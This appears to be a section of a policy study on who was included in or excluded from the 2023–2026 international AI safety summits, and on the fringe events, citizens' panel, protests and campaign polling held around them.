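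The organisers didn't apply their own rule strictly to business. Besides the leading developers, the guest list included the defence company Helsing, the cybersecurity firm Darktrace, Palantir, Salesforce and Sony. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* counted 34 technology companies among the 40 industry entries, 16 of them startups or growing young firms. The 100 places originally planned couldn't have held every group that signed the letter, but about 150 people attended in the end, so the organisers could have found one seat for a union. The left-wing news site Left Foot Forward reported that unions had a seat when the Biden administration held its own AI summit.

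Some people in business felt shut out. Ekaterina Almasque, a partner at the investment firm OpenOcean, told Tech Monitor that policymakers could not regulate AI well without hearing from startups. Ryan Carrier, who runs the AI standards group ForHumanity, warned in the same article of a "closed door, undemocratic meeting with industry".

Ministers also argued that people without a seat at the summit had other chances to speak. The UK government arranged four main events beforehand. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, discussed the country's strengths in AI safety on 11 October, and the British Academy discussed AI for the public good on 12 October. techUK held a session on opportunities and risks on 17 October, and the Royal Society examined risks across the sciences on 25 October. These were part of the programme of 24 events, which also included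 round tables for chief executives, venture capital firms and think tanks. The UK government says ministers attended most of them.

People did discuss jobs and bias at the consultation events, but these were a poor substitute for attending the summit. The government wanted the events to bring in "domestic voices", so a union official who went to one could speak to British ministers but not to the 27 other governments coming to Bletchley. The last of the four main events took place a week before the summit. None of the government's six named partners was a union or a campaign group, and the hosts of all four main events were also invited to the summit.

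A week after the summit, the Labour MP Dawn Butler told the civil servant Emran Mian at the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that some organisations had felt left out. Mian replied that he thought some of the reporting had been "slightly overdone", according to the committee's transcript. He later described the invitations as a judgement about which civil-society organisations, academics and companies should take part, and as an example of "a really open approach" to outside expertise. He did not explain how officials had made that judgement.

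Mian also cited the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, as one way his department had drawn on outside advice. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked whether the government had abolished that board. Mian said it had, explaining that the members' terms had ended. Clark replied that it was normal to replace people when their appointments ended. The board's former interim chair, the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence, had signed the open letter.

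Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, gives a more favourable view in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. Martin asks whether the right people were there and answers "of course not", because the discussion needs far more than a hundred or so people. But he found a wide range of expert opinion in the room and considered the summit much better than the likely alternative of no summit. The signatories had asked for a broader summit rather than its cancellation, so this comparison does not address their complaint.

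### Whether present harms were somebody else's job

The government answered the second complaint by saying that other forums and national policy would deal with discrimination, misinformation and job losses. This division of work is reasonable, provided that someone is actually working on those problems.

MPs tested that claim on 8 November, the day after the government set out its last programme of laws before the general election. The programme contained no AI bill. Clark pointed out that the next chance to legislate might not come until 2025, while the White House was already consulting on a draft memorandum with detailed requirements for federal agencies that use AI in areas such as policing, immigration and housing. Britain had a standard for public bodies to record how they used algorithms, but it was voluntary, and Clark said public bodies had published only six reports in more than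 a year. Mian didn't dispute the number, but replied that existing regulators were already acting, and named the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, and the competition authority. He was confident they had enough power, but had no answer ready when Clark asked whether the Electoral Commission could stop deepfakes from disrupting an election.

This exchange supports the second complaint better than anything in the letter. The government had told campaigners to raise present harms elsewhere, but many of its measures there were voluntary or still under review.

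Present harms did come up at Bletchley, where one round table dealt with risks from integrating AI into society, including bias. Clifford told the committee that he personally rejected the distinction between long-term and short-term risks. He also called it "completely legitimate" to say that the harms of AI go far beyond catastrophes. The organisers kept the press out of the round tables, as Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* reported, so outsiders could not judge how seriously participants took the subject. Martin, who was inside, recalled that fear of extinction dominated some discussions "but by no means all".

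### The joint statement by invited groups

Some of the people invited to the summit soon supported the letter's complaint. On 1 November, the summit's first day, seven organisations and five individual experts published a joint statement, which is on the Ada Lovelace Institute's website as *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). They wrote that the government had invited "only a small subset" of the civil-society groups working on AI, so their own views were "the perspectives of a limited few" and could not replace those of the communities that AI affected. They asked governments to include more people, particularly from outside the richer countries.

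The complaint of exclusion carries more weight from invited groups than from people outside, because the invited groups gave up something by making it. An invited group gains status if everybody accepts it as the voice of civil society, and these groups gave up some of that status.

Most of the statement is about law. The signatories wanted governments to enforce existing laws against discrimination and breaches of privacy, and to pass new ones where necessary. They wanted the new laws to require independent testing at every stage of development and use, make somebody legally liable when things go wrong, and let regulators punish offenders. Companies, they wrote, "cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework". They said that researchers who advise governments should be independent of the industry, and that regulators and researchers should set the terms of their own access to companies'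 systems. They also objected to studying AI safety purely in laboratories, because a system's effects depend on where it is used and on whom.

The Future of Life Institute's draft declaration also included independent testing and legal liability, so the two camps shared some demands that week. One catastrophic-risk group, the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, did sign. The other five on the guest list did not, perhaps because they objected to a text that put present harms first, or because nobody asked them. Governments at Bletchley agreed only to voluntary testing, and neither camp got the legislation it wanted.

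The list of signatories to the statement shows that critics who wanted action on present harms had more seats than the guest-list count suggests. Alondra Nelson came from the Institute for Advanced Study, Chinasa Okolo from the Brookings Institution, Camille François from Columbia, Deborah Raji from Berkeley and Marietje Schaake from Stanford. The table lists all five institutions as universities or research bodies. These critics were still researchers and policy experts. The statement mentions systems that influence workers' pay and wellbeing, but none of the signatories had been elected by workers to speak about those systems.

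### From Bletchley to Seoul

The open letter succeeded as publicity. The campaign's own log, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), has 49 entries for the week around the summit, including a Financial Times exclusive and coverage on the BBC's main evening news. But there is no sign that the letter changed the guest list, and two days was too little time to change the programme.

The next summit came closer to what the signatories had wanted, at least in its programme and declaration. The programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) included a ministers' session on the negative social and economic effects of AI, such as those on the labour market, disinformation, bias and energy use. In the Seoul Declaration, governments promised to "actively" include a wide range of stakeholders. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) mentioned the Bletchley letter when it reported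 this promise, but this comparison doesn't show that the letter caused it, and South Korea had its own reasons for making "inclusivity" a theme.

The Seoul participants list, also published as the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), has nine entries under academia and civil society, down from 46 at Bletchley. Sorted by the same rule as the Bletchley entries, they are two universities, four research bodies, two catastrophic-risk groups (the Future of Life Institute and Concordia AI), one present-harm group (Humane Intelligence, which organises public testing of AI models) and again no trade union. None of the five present-harm groups from Bletchley is on the list. Companies and related bodies have 18 entries, twice as many as academia and civil society, whereas at Bletchley they had slightly fewer than that group. The categories are not very strict, since the Technology Innovation Institute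 of Abu Dhabi was listed under academia and civil society at Bletchley but among the companies at Seoul.

The whole Seoul summit was smaller, which explains part of the fall. The ministers' meeting reused the Bletchley invitation list, so some of the missing groups may have been invited but not attended. Reusing the list would not have helped Korean campaigners, since no Korean campaign group had been at Bletchley.

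### The Korean statement of May 2024

Six South Korean organisations objected on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit. The title of their statement, *인공지능의위험성으로부터시민의안전과인권을보호하기위한 견고한국제규범을마련할것을한국정부와각국정부에촉구한다* (Minbyun, 2024), calls for robust international rules to protect citizens from the risks of AI. The signatories were Minbyun, an association of lawyers for democracy and human rights; the civic watchdog People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy; the digital-rights network Jinbonet; the Institute for Digital Rights; a committee of the cultural organisation Cultural Action; and a campaign for free healthcare.

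The six welcomed the summit's purpose, approved of the Bletchley meeting and a recent UN resolution on AI, and hoped that Seoul would move from abstract principles to concrete and effective rules. But they objected to how South Korea was running the event. They wrote that the official website did not properly explain how the summit would work or who would take part, and that the organisers had not invited groups that criticised the government's AI policy. Without an open process, they argued, the public would have little reason to trust the resulting rules.

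The Korean text is a little harsher than the English version that follows it. In the Korean, excluding civil society damages the value of inclusion "from the start", while in the English the summit "inadvertently undermines" it. The Korean also introduces the lack of invitations with "above all", while the English calls it "regrettable".

The six also argued that inclusion means letting poorer countries and disadvantaged groups take part in governing AI, not only receive its benefits or buy its products. They preferred an open forum to "an elite club of a few developed countries". At home, they accused the science ministry of contradicting itself. It wanted to prevent deepfakes and other abuses, but defended the lack of penalties in its AI bill by saying that too much regulation could hold back the industry. They asked the new National Assembly for a law with real force, and asked other governments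 for international rules that companies could not evade by moving between countries.

The participants list is consistent with their complaint about invitations, since its only Korean entries under academia and civil society are Seoul National University and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. But this doesn't prove that the government kept the six away because they were critics. A government that wanted to punish criticism could have invited friendlier Korean campaigners, and the list has none of those either. A preference for companies and scientists explains the result at least as well. As for disclosure, the list now online dates from 13 June, three weeks after the summit, and it's unclear how much of it the public could see on 20 May.

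The Korean government does not seem to have replied to the six organisations directly, but officials did say that civil society was taking part in the summit. On the day of the statement, the science ministry told journalists that leading figures from government, industry, academia and civil society would join the ministers' session, according to Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*. The science minister, Lee Jong-ho, again named civil society among the participants in his closing remarks, which appear in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. This was true, since the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Future of Life Institute were on the list, but it did not answer a complaint about Korean groups. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' account of the same session, *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs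 and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), mentions only governments, international organisations, companies and researchers.

The disagreement was partly over the meaning of "inclusivity". South Korea's presidential office explained it as making AI fair for countries of the Global South, according to *AI Seoul Summit to discuss ways to make AI equitable* (Son, 2024). By that definition, South Korea could call its summit inclusive without inviting any local campaigners. The six organisations had objected to this idea of inclusion, in which governments share out the benefits of AI and other people receive them.

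### How the two complaints compare

The British and Korean campaigners both said that their governments had promised an inclusive discussion and then picked the participants they preferred. The British signatories also thought the summit had the wrong subject. The Korean groups largely accepted the subject but wanted stricter rules about it. Their criticism of the procedure was stronger than the British campaigners', as they accused their government of leaving out its opponents and hiding who would attend.

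The British campaigners also got more of a response. Ministers answered questions in Parliament, published a guest list before the summit opened, and sent two organisers to answer MPs' questions a week later. These answers were incomplete, but they allow a fairly detailed check of the complaint, which was right about unions but overstated the exclusion of critics. The Korean complaint can be checked only against a short list on a British website.

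Neither campaign won a seat for the people it spoke for. Attendance was much broader in Paris, where France had made the future of work one of the summit's themes. In South Korea, the dispute continued after the government that hosted the summit left office. In June 2025, Minbyun, Jinbonet, People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and two other groups criticised the next government for putting the promotion of AI first, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI policy needs more balance, civil society groups say* (2025).

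## Fringe events in London and Paris

Many critics of the Bletchley guest list, and some people on it, attended public meetings in London during the week of the summit. Campaigners and researchers held similar meetings around the Paris summit. At these fringe events, people without a government invitation could discuss topics the host had left out, and sometimes meet ministers and company executives. The events widened the debate, but there is no evidence that any of them changed a summit declaration.

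### The AI Fringe

The AI Fringe ran from 30 October to 3 November 2023, mainly at the British Library, with other events in cities including Oxford, Bristol and Edinburgh. Milltown Partners, a communications consultancy, organised it. The final report, *Perspectives from the AI Fringe*, lists 24 partners, including Google DeepMind, Accenture, Barclays, Mozilla and the Institute for the Future of Work, which studies how technology changes jobs. None of the 24 is a trade union. At least eight of the partners, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and techUK, also had a place at the Bletchley summit.

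The organisers' report contains no budget or attendance figure. Its civil-society contributors complained that much of the work on show depended on goodwill.

*AI Fringe* (Smith, 2023) records a theme for each day. Monday was about "AI for everyone", and Tuesday about what AI safety means in practice. Wednesday covered biology, people, culture and climate, Thursday covered work, safety, law and democracy, and on Friday speakers discussed what should come next. The government had kept several of these subjects off the Bletchley agenda. *AI Safety Summit Diary* (Neff, 2023) describes a panel on work that included the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Institute for the Future of Work. On the first day, Neff heard the lawyer Linda Bonyo, who had managed to travel to Britain, ask about the 10,000 other African lawyers who could not get a visa.

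The organisers published their conclusions on 26 February 2024, almost four months after the summit. Academics, civil-society groups and businesses each wrote a chapter, and the editors noted that the text did not represent the view of any single organisation. All three groups wanted better training in AI skills. The civil-society and business contributors also agreed that regulators needed more money and power.

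Civil-society groups and businesses disagreed about what regulators should do with that power. The civil-society groups wanted an act of Parliament that would let regulators demand information about AI systems and enforce their decisions. They wrote that there was strong evidence against relying on voluntary codes like those suggested at the summit. They also thought the new AI Safety Institute focused too much on frontier models and laboratory tests, and should study how AI systems behave in places such as hospitals. Businesses asked for clear rules too, but wanted the government to develop them in close partnership with industry and adapt them to each use of AI.

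The business chapter also contains a version of the distraction argument, which is that debate about exceptional future scenarios drew attention away from the effects AI was already having on people's lives. This fits poorly with the common suspicion among the summit's critics that industry wanted the debate to focus on catastrophe. But the AI company Faculty edited the chapter for businesses in general, many of which buy AI rather than build frontier models, and their interests can differ from those of OpenAI or Google.

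Later editions were much smaller and took place after the summits. The Fringe returned for half a day on 5 June 2024, two weeks after the Seoul summit, with two main panel discussions, according to AIhub's *AI Fringe 2024* (2024). For the 2026 summit in India, Milltown Partners' *AI Fringe x techUK* advertised a "debrief" in London, a discussion with drinks that the Fringe and techUK offered jointly. Meetings held after a summit cannot influence it, though they can help people prepare for the next one.

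### Two meetings on the eve of Bletchley

Some campaigners wanted their own event. On 7 October, Rachel Coldicutt, whose organisation Promising Trouble works on technology and social justice, announced the AI and Society Forum. In *AI Safety is a Social Problem*, Coldicutt (2023) explained that many people in civil society had spent the summer trying to widen the summit's scope and make it more open, but had clearly failed. The press release announcing the summit had quoted five companies and nobody from a university or a charity.

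The forum took place on 31 October at the Wellcome Collection, a museum and library in London, with 154 free tickets available. Coldicutt intended it for campaigners and people with direct experience of the problems, especially those without the support of a large institution. The announced topics included policing and borders, workers' rights, misinformation and the climate effects of data centres. Apart from a couple of invited speeches, attendees would decide most of the programme.

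The organisers released the tickets in three batches to stop better-connected groups from taking all the places. They wanted to include people and organisations with little presence at the other events that week. The AI and Society Forum page lists allocations for "changemakers", think tanks and policymakers, academics, funders and other social-purpose institutions, and businesses. These categories were not very well suited to that aim, because most describe professionals who already work on policy. They could prevent one profession from dominating, but they couldn't guarantee that warehouse workers or benefit claimants would attend.

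Connected by Data, which had helped coordinate the October open letter, held a workshop at the forum and asked participants to write their own agenda for Bletchley Park. According to *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?* (Freeguard, 2023), one assumption behind the workshop was that important work to align people happens before a summit begins. The summit opened the next morning, so by that standard the alternative agenda was only an exercise.

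That same afternoon, people worried about human extinction met at Wilton Hall, next to Bletchley Park. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to make the public aware of such dangers, organised the meeting with the AI company Conjecture. According to London Futurists' *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell*, the programme was a talk by Russell, a reply by Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, and a panel. The panellists included Max Tegmark and Mark Brakel of FLI, the investor Jaan Tallinn, a journalist from The Economist and Ron Roozendaal, a senior official at the Dutch interior ministry. Admission was free, and the organisers streamed the meeting online.

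The Wilton Hall organisers had less reason than Coldicutt to feel excluded. Conjecture and FLI were on the official guest list, and according to the announcement, several summit participants would attend. The organisers wanted the politicians to avoid distraction, understand the main risks and start on practical measures. The Dutch official on the panel also gave them a possible route to one of the governments that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. But those governments published the declaration the next day, so a good argument at Wilton Hall could at most have affected how participants discussed it.

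### The People's Panel on AI

The People's Panel was the most careful attempt to involve people who don't work on AI. Connected by Data organised it, and Hopkins Van Mil, a company that runs public discussions, led the sessions. The panel was funded by the Mozilla Foundation, the Accelerate research programme and the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public. According to Connected by Data (2024), the team had only six weeks to design and deliver it.

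The Sortition Foundation, which chooses members of citizens' assemblies by lottery, wrote to people who had already agreed to receive such invitations. More than 490 were interested, and the foundation drew 12 names (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1*). It used a stratified random sample, which means it drew names at random but made sure the group resembled the population. Half the members were women, and the members were aged 22 to 70 and came from towns and villages across England. Some could explain how AI works, while others had never thought about it. Eleven took part in the week in London, including retired engineers, carers, civil servants and tearoom owners.

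Everyone in the draw had volunteered, so the foundation could balance the group by age or region but could not include people who would never join such a panel. Eleven people are also far too few to measure public opinion. A panel like this is useful for finding out what people conclude after they have had time to study and debate a subject, which an opinion poll can't show.

The panel met in London from Tuesday to Friday. On Tuesday it heard Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, speak at the British Library. On Wednesday members tried out generative AI tools and questioned scientists one to one. During the week they spoke to expert witnesses and watched the livestream from Bletchley, and each day they discussed what they had learned. They worked on their recommendations on Friday morning, then presented them to an audience from government, industry, universities and civil society.

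Tennison and Davies of Connected by Data recall in *Let's give people power over AI* that the members' main feeling at the start was fear. The members became more hopeful as they learned what the tools could not do. ChatGPT, for example, couldn't tell them the day's weather, because its training data ended earlier. This is the organisers' own impression, but it conflicts with the idea that the public needs reassurance before it can discuss AI sensibly.

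Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, lists the seven recommendations, which in short were:

1. A global body to govern AI, with citizens and impartial experts as well as governments, and with a role for poorer countries.
2. A British system of AI governance that puts citizens at the centre of decisions.
3. Efforts to teach people about the risks and opportunities of AI at school, at home, at work and in their communities.
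4. Training for people whose work changes because of AI, perhaps from a fund that employers pay into.
5. A continuing national conversation about AI, including a future for the panel itself.
6. Collaboration on a shared vision of life in which AI serves human needs.
7. Openness from everyone involved, for example through a "black box" like an aircraft's flight recorder, which would protect trade secrets but let investigators see what happened when something went wrong.

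Some items on the panel's list are too general to test. The global body and the flight recorder are more specific. The global body resembles the agency FLI had proposed in September, except that citizens would help run it. Governments had chosen to work through existing organisations two days before the panel presented its list.

The panel also assessed the summit and the Fringe, and its views didn't match those of either camp. Members were glad that the Bletchley Declaration acknowledged that safety matters, and they wanted practical systems to deal with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. They also wanted more discussion of the climate, the power of technologists, and the harm AI already does through social media. In the Fringe's final report, panel members asked why Britain was not developing stronger binding law. One asked, "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?"

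People from techUK, Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Google responded at the presentation. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, praised the panel for insisting that the public take part in these discussions, and two panel members opened techUK's ethics conference that December. But the UK government does not seem to have replied to the recommendations. Two weeks after the summit, Davies welcomed a mention of the panel by the environmental charity Global Action Plan and asked readers to report any others (*People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*, 2023). In March 2024, Connected by Data said one remaining challenge was to get policymakers to take the recommendations seriously.

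The panel's own future was uncertain too. Its members kept meeting online every month, which nobody had planned, but the organisers had committed time to support them only until the end of March. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024) asked for sponsors. It also called for the organisers of future summits to run a similar public review alongside each summit, and for sponsors to help pay for it.

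### Safety events around the Paris summit

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) started its Paris events months before the summit, which gave it more time to influence the preparations than the London organisers had. Its AI Safety Breakfasts brought together experts and interested people to discuss summit topics in English and French. FLI dates the series to September 2024, although it published the first session, with Stuart Russell, on 5 August. In the second, published in October, the AI governance specialist Charlotte Stix discussed model evaluation, deceptive behaviour by AI systems, and the summits.

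The breakfasts had no formal link to the official programme. FLI made its demands through other channels. In November it published recommendations to the summit on understanding AI risks, international cooperation and safety standards. Imane Bello, who was responsible for FLI's work on the summits, helped write the memo by Velasco and colleagues. The breakfasts may have helped FLI build contacts in a country where it was less well known, but there is no sign that they changed the French agenda.

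The largest gathering of safety researchers on the Paris fringe was probably the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), held in the days before the leaders met. Alistair Knott, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, took notes and reports on the speeches in *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*. Tegmark argued that people could have useful AI tools without building artificial general intelligence (systems that match or surpass humans at most tasks), and that the United States and China should cooperate to prevent it. The economist Joseph Stiglitz considered the main problems social and political, and wanted regulation, taxes and intellectual-property rules to align companies' interests with society's.

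Other speakers discussed harm that was already visible. The Filipino journalist Maria Ressa said that online information systems reward lying and help to elect autocrats. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, wanted regulators to make companies account fully for their energy use and emissions, and suggested that the EU treat climate damage as a risk under its AI Act. Another session was about how citizens' assemblies could help to decide which values AI systems should follow. The programme thus covered the concerns of both camps reflected in the association's name, but the speakers didn't all agree on priorities. Tegmark and Stiglitz in particular disagreed about the central problem.

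Several of these speakers could also make their case at the official summit, where Knott lists Stiglitz, Ressa, Tegmark and Russell among those present. But EU governments already had the declaration's final text, so the speakers were probably too late to change it. Knott found nothing concrete about AI safety in the declaration, and no mention of the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley.

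The Paris fringe events also drew critics of regulation and government staff. At a separate conference on AI, science and society, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called AI regulation "medieval". Staff of national AI safety institutes met at a workshop beside the summit, where speakers called the summit "a wasted opportunity" and complained that it had not made AI companies present their safety procedures for criticism. Charities' lack of invitations was only part of the problem, since government safety experts also had to make this point at a side event. Knott asked how anything from the side events could get into the agreements that leaders signed, but did not find an answer.

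### Wider debate or borrowed legitimacy

Supporters of fringe events can point to the people the events brought together. Neff describes a dinner, hosted by an investor and Google DeepMind's head of policy, for people who had attended the Bletchley summit or the Fringe. Guests came from The Future Society, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the University of California, Berkeley. Groups that had criticised the summit, including Promising Trouble and Connected by Data, also contributed to the Fringe's joint civil-society chapter. These contacts matter because campaigners need allies inside governments and companies, but companies often provided the setting for them. On the eve of the summit, Neff went from the Fringe to a reception at Google DeepMind's headquarters, where Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan spoke.

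A more suspicious view is that the fringe gave the government an easy way to look inclusive. Donelan opened the AI Fringe and called such events "absolutely crucial" for making the voices of broader society heard, according to the UK government's transcript, *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*. She did not promise in the speech to pass on what those voices said. A week after the summit, the Labour MP Kevin Brennan asked Donelan in Parliament why the creative industries had been left out. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), the answer was that the summit lasted only two days, not everybody could attend, and ministers had held several round tables with the creative industries beforehand.

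That exchange also shows that the government didn't need the Fringe to defend itself, because it could cite its own consultations. Taking part in the fringe didn't silence the critics either. Connected by Data ran the People's Panel in the same week that it promoted the open letter, and the Fringe's civil-society authors were still criticising voluntary codes months later. If the government hoped a speech at the British Library would win approval, it had little success.

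The stronger objection is that the most open events had the weakest connection to decisions. The British Academy held its official round table in private, but the results were supposed to feed directly into summit planning. The Fringe was open to the public but had no such arrangement. Its organisers were proud of their independence, which helps people who want to criticise the host, but it also meant that no official had a duty to read or answer the results.

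Fringe ideas may have reached official policy in two cases, but neither is convincing. In one, the editors of the Fringe's final report were encouraged to see bias, privacy and skills in the British government's February 2024 response to its consultation on AI regulation. But governments had already included bias and privacy in the Bletchley Declaration, which came out on the third day of the Fringe, and the British government had announced £118 million for AI skills before the summit. The response could therefore have covered all three subjects without the Fringe.

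The French consultation is a better match. In November 2023 the People's Panel asked whether the public could have a greater role in setting the agenda of the coming summits in South Korea and France, and France later consulted thousands of citizens. But nothing connects France's decision to the panel, and France has its own tradition of citizens' assemblies. The consultation also differed from Connected by Data's proposal because it collected opinions before the summit, whereas the People's Panel had followed the discussions and judged them.

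India's 2026 summit recorded 600,000 participants, but critics still complained that companies had captured the event and that civil society had been physically excluded, according to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026). Okolo had signed the 2023 joint statement at Bletchley that asked governments to include more people.

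## Protests and public campaigns before the summits

PauseAI demonstrated around all three summits to demand a treaty that would halt the most powerful AI projects. Other campaigners bought adverts and commissioned opinion polls. Governments did not open treaty talks at any of the summits. PauseAI has suggested that its first protest helped bring about the Bletchley summit, but there is little evidence for this.

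### Why PauseAI wanted summits

PauseAI wants governments to stop companies from training AI systems more powerful than the best existing ones until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under human control. In 2024 it set this limit at GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the previous year, and wanted an international agency similar to the one that inspects nuclear plants, according to DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024). PauseAI's proposed pause has no end date and, unlike the one in the Future of Life Institute's open letter, no minimum length.

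PauseAI's *Why we need AI Safety Summits* argues that AI companies are in a race, so none can stop alone without falling behind, and that countries are in the same position. A pause therefore has to be international, which requires a treaty, and countries have to meet in person to negotiate one. PauseAI concludes that "the only way to achieve a true pause is through a summit". Its examples of success are the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Stockholm Convention of 2001 on long-lasting toxic pollutants.

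The last step is the weakest. States negotiated both treaties in United Nations talks set up for that purpose. The AI summits each lasted two days and had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, so a summit could at most have started the process.

### The first protest and the Bletchley announcement

PauseAI writes that its primary goal was to convince one government to organise a summit, and that Britain announced one "just 5 weeks after the first PauseAI protest". Readers will probably infer that the protest caused the announcement, though PauseAI does not quite say so.

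The dates don't fit. Rishi Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, so the first protest should have taken place in early May. But the earliest London protest on PauseAI's list began on 19 May, outside Google DeepMind, less than three weeks before the announcement. The group may have been counting from an earlier event that it left off the list. The London protest was modest. Jones recalls in *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI* that Joseph Miller and Alistair Stewart set up a table and a banner and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies.

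The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* gave other reasons: the previous week's warning by experts about AI, the G7 leaders' agreement at Hiroshima on a shared approach, and Sunak's May meeting with the heads of three AI companies. At that meeting they discussed possible international collaboration on regulation, according to Fox Business' *British Prime Minister, AI company leaders vow to work together*.

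Sunak also had political motives. ITV's *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported that he hoped to persuade President Biden that Britain should lead on AI, with a global regulator based there and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Ada Derana's *UK to host world’s first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) described him as struggling to show that Britain still mattered after Brexit.

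The announcement doesn't mention protests, although governments rarely credit protesters even when they listen to them. The reaction of Campaign for AI Safety, another group that wanted a moratorium, is better evidence of how much the protest mattered. When Sunak promised to look into the risk of extinction, the group said the AI safety community's collective efforts were "bearing some fruit", but it congratulated the researcher David Krueger and the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the experts' warning. The protest may have added a little to the general alarm that spring, but the summit is easy to explain without it.

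### At the fence of Bletchley Park

After Britain promised a summit, PauseAI tried to influence what it would do. At a protest in late June, its members urged Sunak to "lead by example" and pause the development of more dangerous systems in Britain (PauseAI, 2023). They objected that he wanted the new AI taskforce to speed up British AI as well as make it safe.

On 21 October the group protested in Parliament Square. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* advertised the protest as taking place in seven places across six countries. Stewart, one of the London organisers, had become slightly more optimistic about politicians and thought the government was taking the subject seriously compared with others. "Our job as protesters is to be saying we are not doing enough," Stewart told Foot (2023) in *New Pause AI demand for moratorium*.

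The Bletchley protest took place on 1 November, the summit's first day. PauseAI (2023) called for "an immediate and indefinite pause" on frontier AI research. It asked policymakers to forbid companies from building a superintelligence and to apply regulation and hardware restrictions before training starts, because a new capability is hard to contain once it exists. It also asked companies to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle, and urged the summit's guests to put safety before economic growth. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative, had already called a pause "premature" and did not expect "hard controls" from the summit.

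The protesters didn't get near the guests. Rowley (2023), in *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, describes heavy rain, high metal fences and tens of police on foot, bicycles and horses. One protester, Kabir Kumar, who had an eight-year-old sister, worried that she would not live to become an adult. Neither Rowley nor PauseAI says how many people protested.

The protest came too late to affect the Bletchley Declaration. PauseAI regretted the lack of a binding treaty but welcomed governments' acknowledgement of the risks, including problems of controlling AI.

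### Adverts for and against the summit's subject

ControlAI, a campaign group formed in October 2023, had a narrower aim than PauseAI. It opposed "responsible scaling policies" such as Anthropic's, arguing that they only looked cautious and would let companies keep building stronger models without real limits. Campaign for AI Safety ran a small billboard campaign in London asking for a pause on scaling, and described ControlAI's campaign there as bigger (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023).

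In *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, ControlAI says it made AI a front-page topic in Britain, "reversed" an endorsement of scaling policies, and ensured that the summit's communiqué did not endorse them. It adds that Sunak refused to use the term even when asked directly, and it lists among its achievements a speech in which he recognised the risk of extinction.

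The Bletchley Declaration doesn't endorse scaling policies, but the practices that the British government recommended to companies beforehand included "responsible capability scaling", which is much the same idea. ControlAI's success was therefore largely in keeping the term out of the declaration. That success was also brief, because 16 companies promised at Seoul six months later to publish safety frameworks, which PauseAI calls responsible scaling policies. As for the speech, Sunak's government had already cited the experts' warning in June, four months before ControlAI existed.

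Critics focused on AI's present harms also advertised. On the summit's second day, The Citizens, the group that had accused Sunak's advisers of cronyism, aimed online adverts at phones and computers in and around Bletchley Park. The adverts used AI-generated images to accuse Sunak of letting Meta, Twitter and other platforms control him, according to The Citizens' *Advocates Target AI Safety Summit w/ Digital Ads* (2023). The group's director, Clara Maguire, wanted delegates to experience being targeted with altered images of politicians. "AI risks aren't frontier, they're here," Maguire said. The Citizens' campaign objected to the summit discussing superintelligence at all, and delegates could see it alongside another campaign that called the summit too timid on the subject.

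### What the polls can show

A week before Bletchley, ControlAI published a poll that YouGov had conducted for it on 18 and 19 October. These are some of the results in ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023):

| Proposal | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Ban deepfakes | 86% | 5% |
| Global watchdog for AI | 78% | 8% |
| Make companies register large training runs | 74% | 8% |
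| Regulate the creation of models, as well as their use | 71% | 9% |
| Limits on models that people don't understand | 69% | 11% |
| Treaty banning "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% | Not given |
| Slow down the increase in AI capabilities | 57% | 24% |

ControlAI's summary gives no sample size and mostly paraphrases the questions, which makes the figures hard to judge. It also contains careless errors, such as dating the Brexit referendum to 2017 instead of 2016.

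Every proposal in the poll won a majority. ControlAI treats this as a sign of consensus, but survey respondents tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, especially on unfamiliar subjects. It's doubtful that three quarters of British voters had a view about registering training runs before YouGov asked them. *What does the public think about AI*, a review of such surveys, warns that attitudes have many sides and that AI itself is "a varied and shifting concept".

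Of the proposals in the table, slowing AI down had the least support and by far the most opposition. It was also the closest to what PauseAI wanted. According to ControlAI's summary, 74% agreed that policy should aim to stop AI from "rapidly" acquiring superhuman abilities. Campaign for AI Safety made this result sound stronger by omitting "rapidly" and telling its supporters that 74% thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities.

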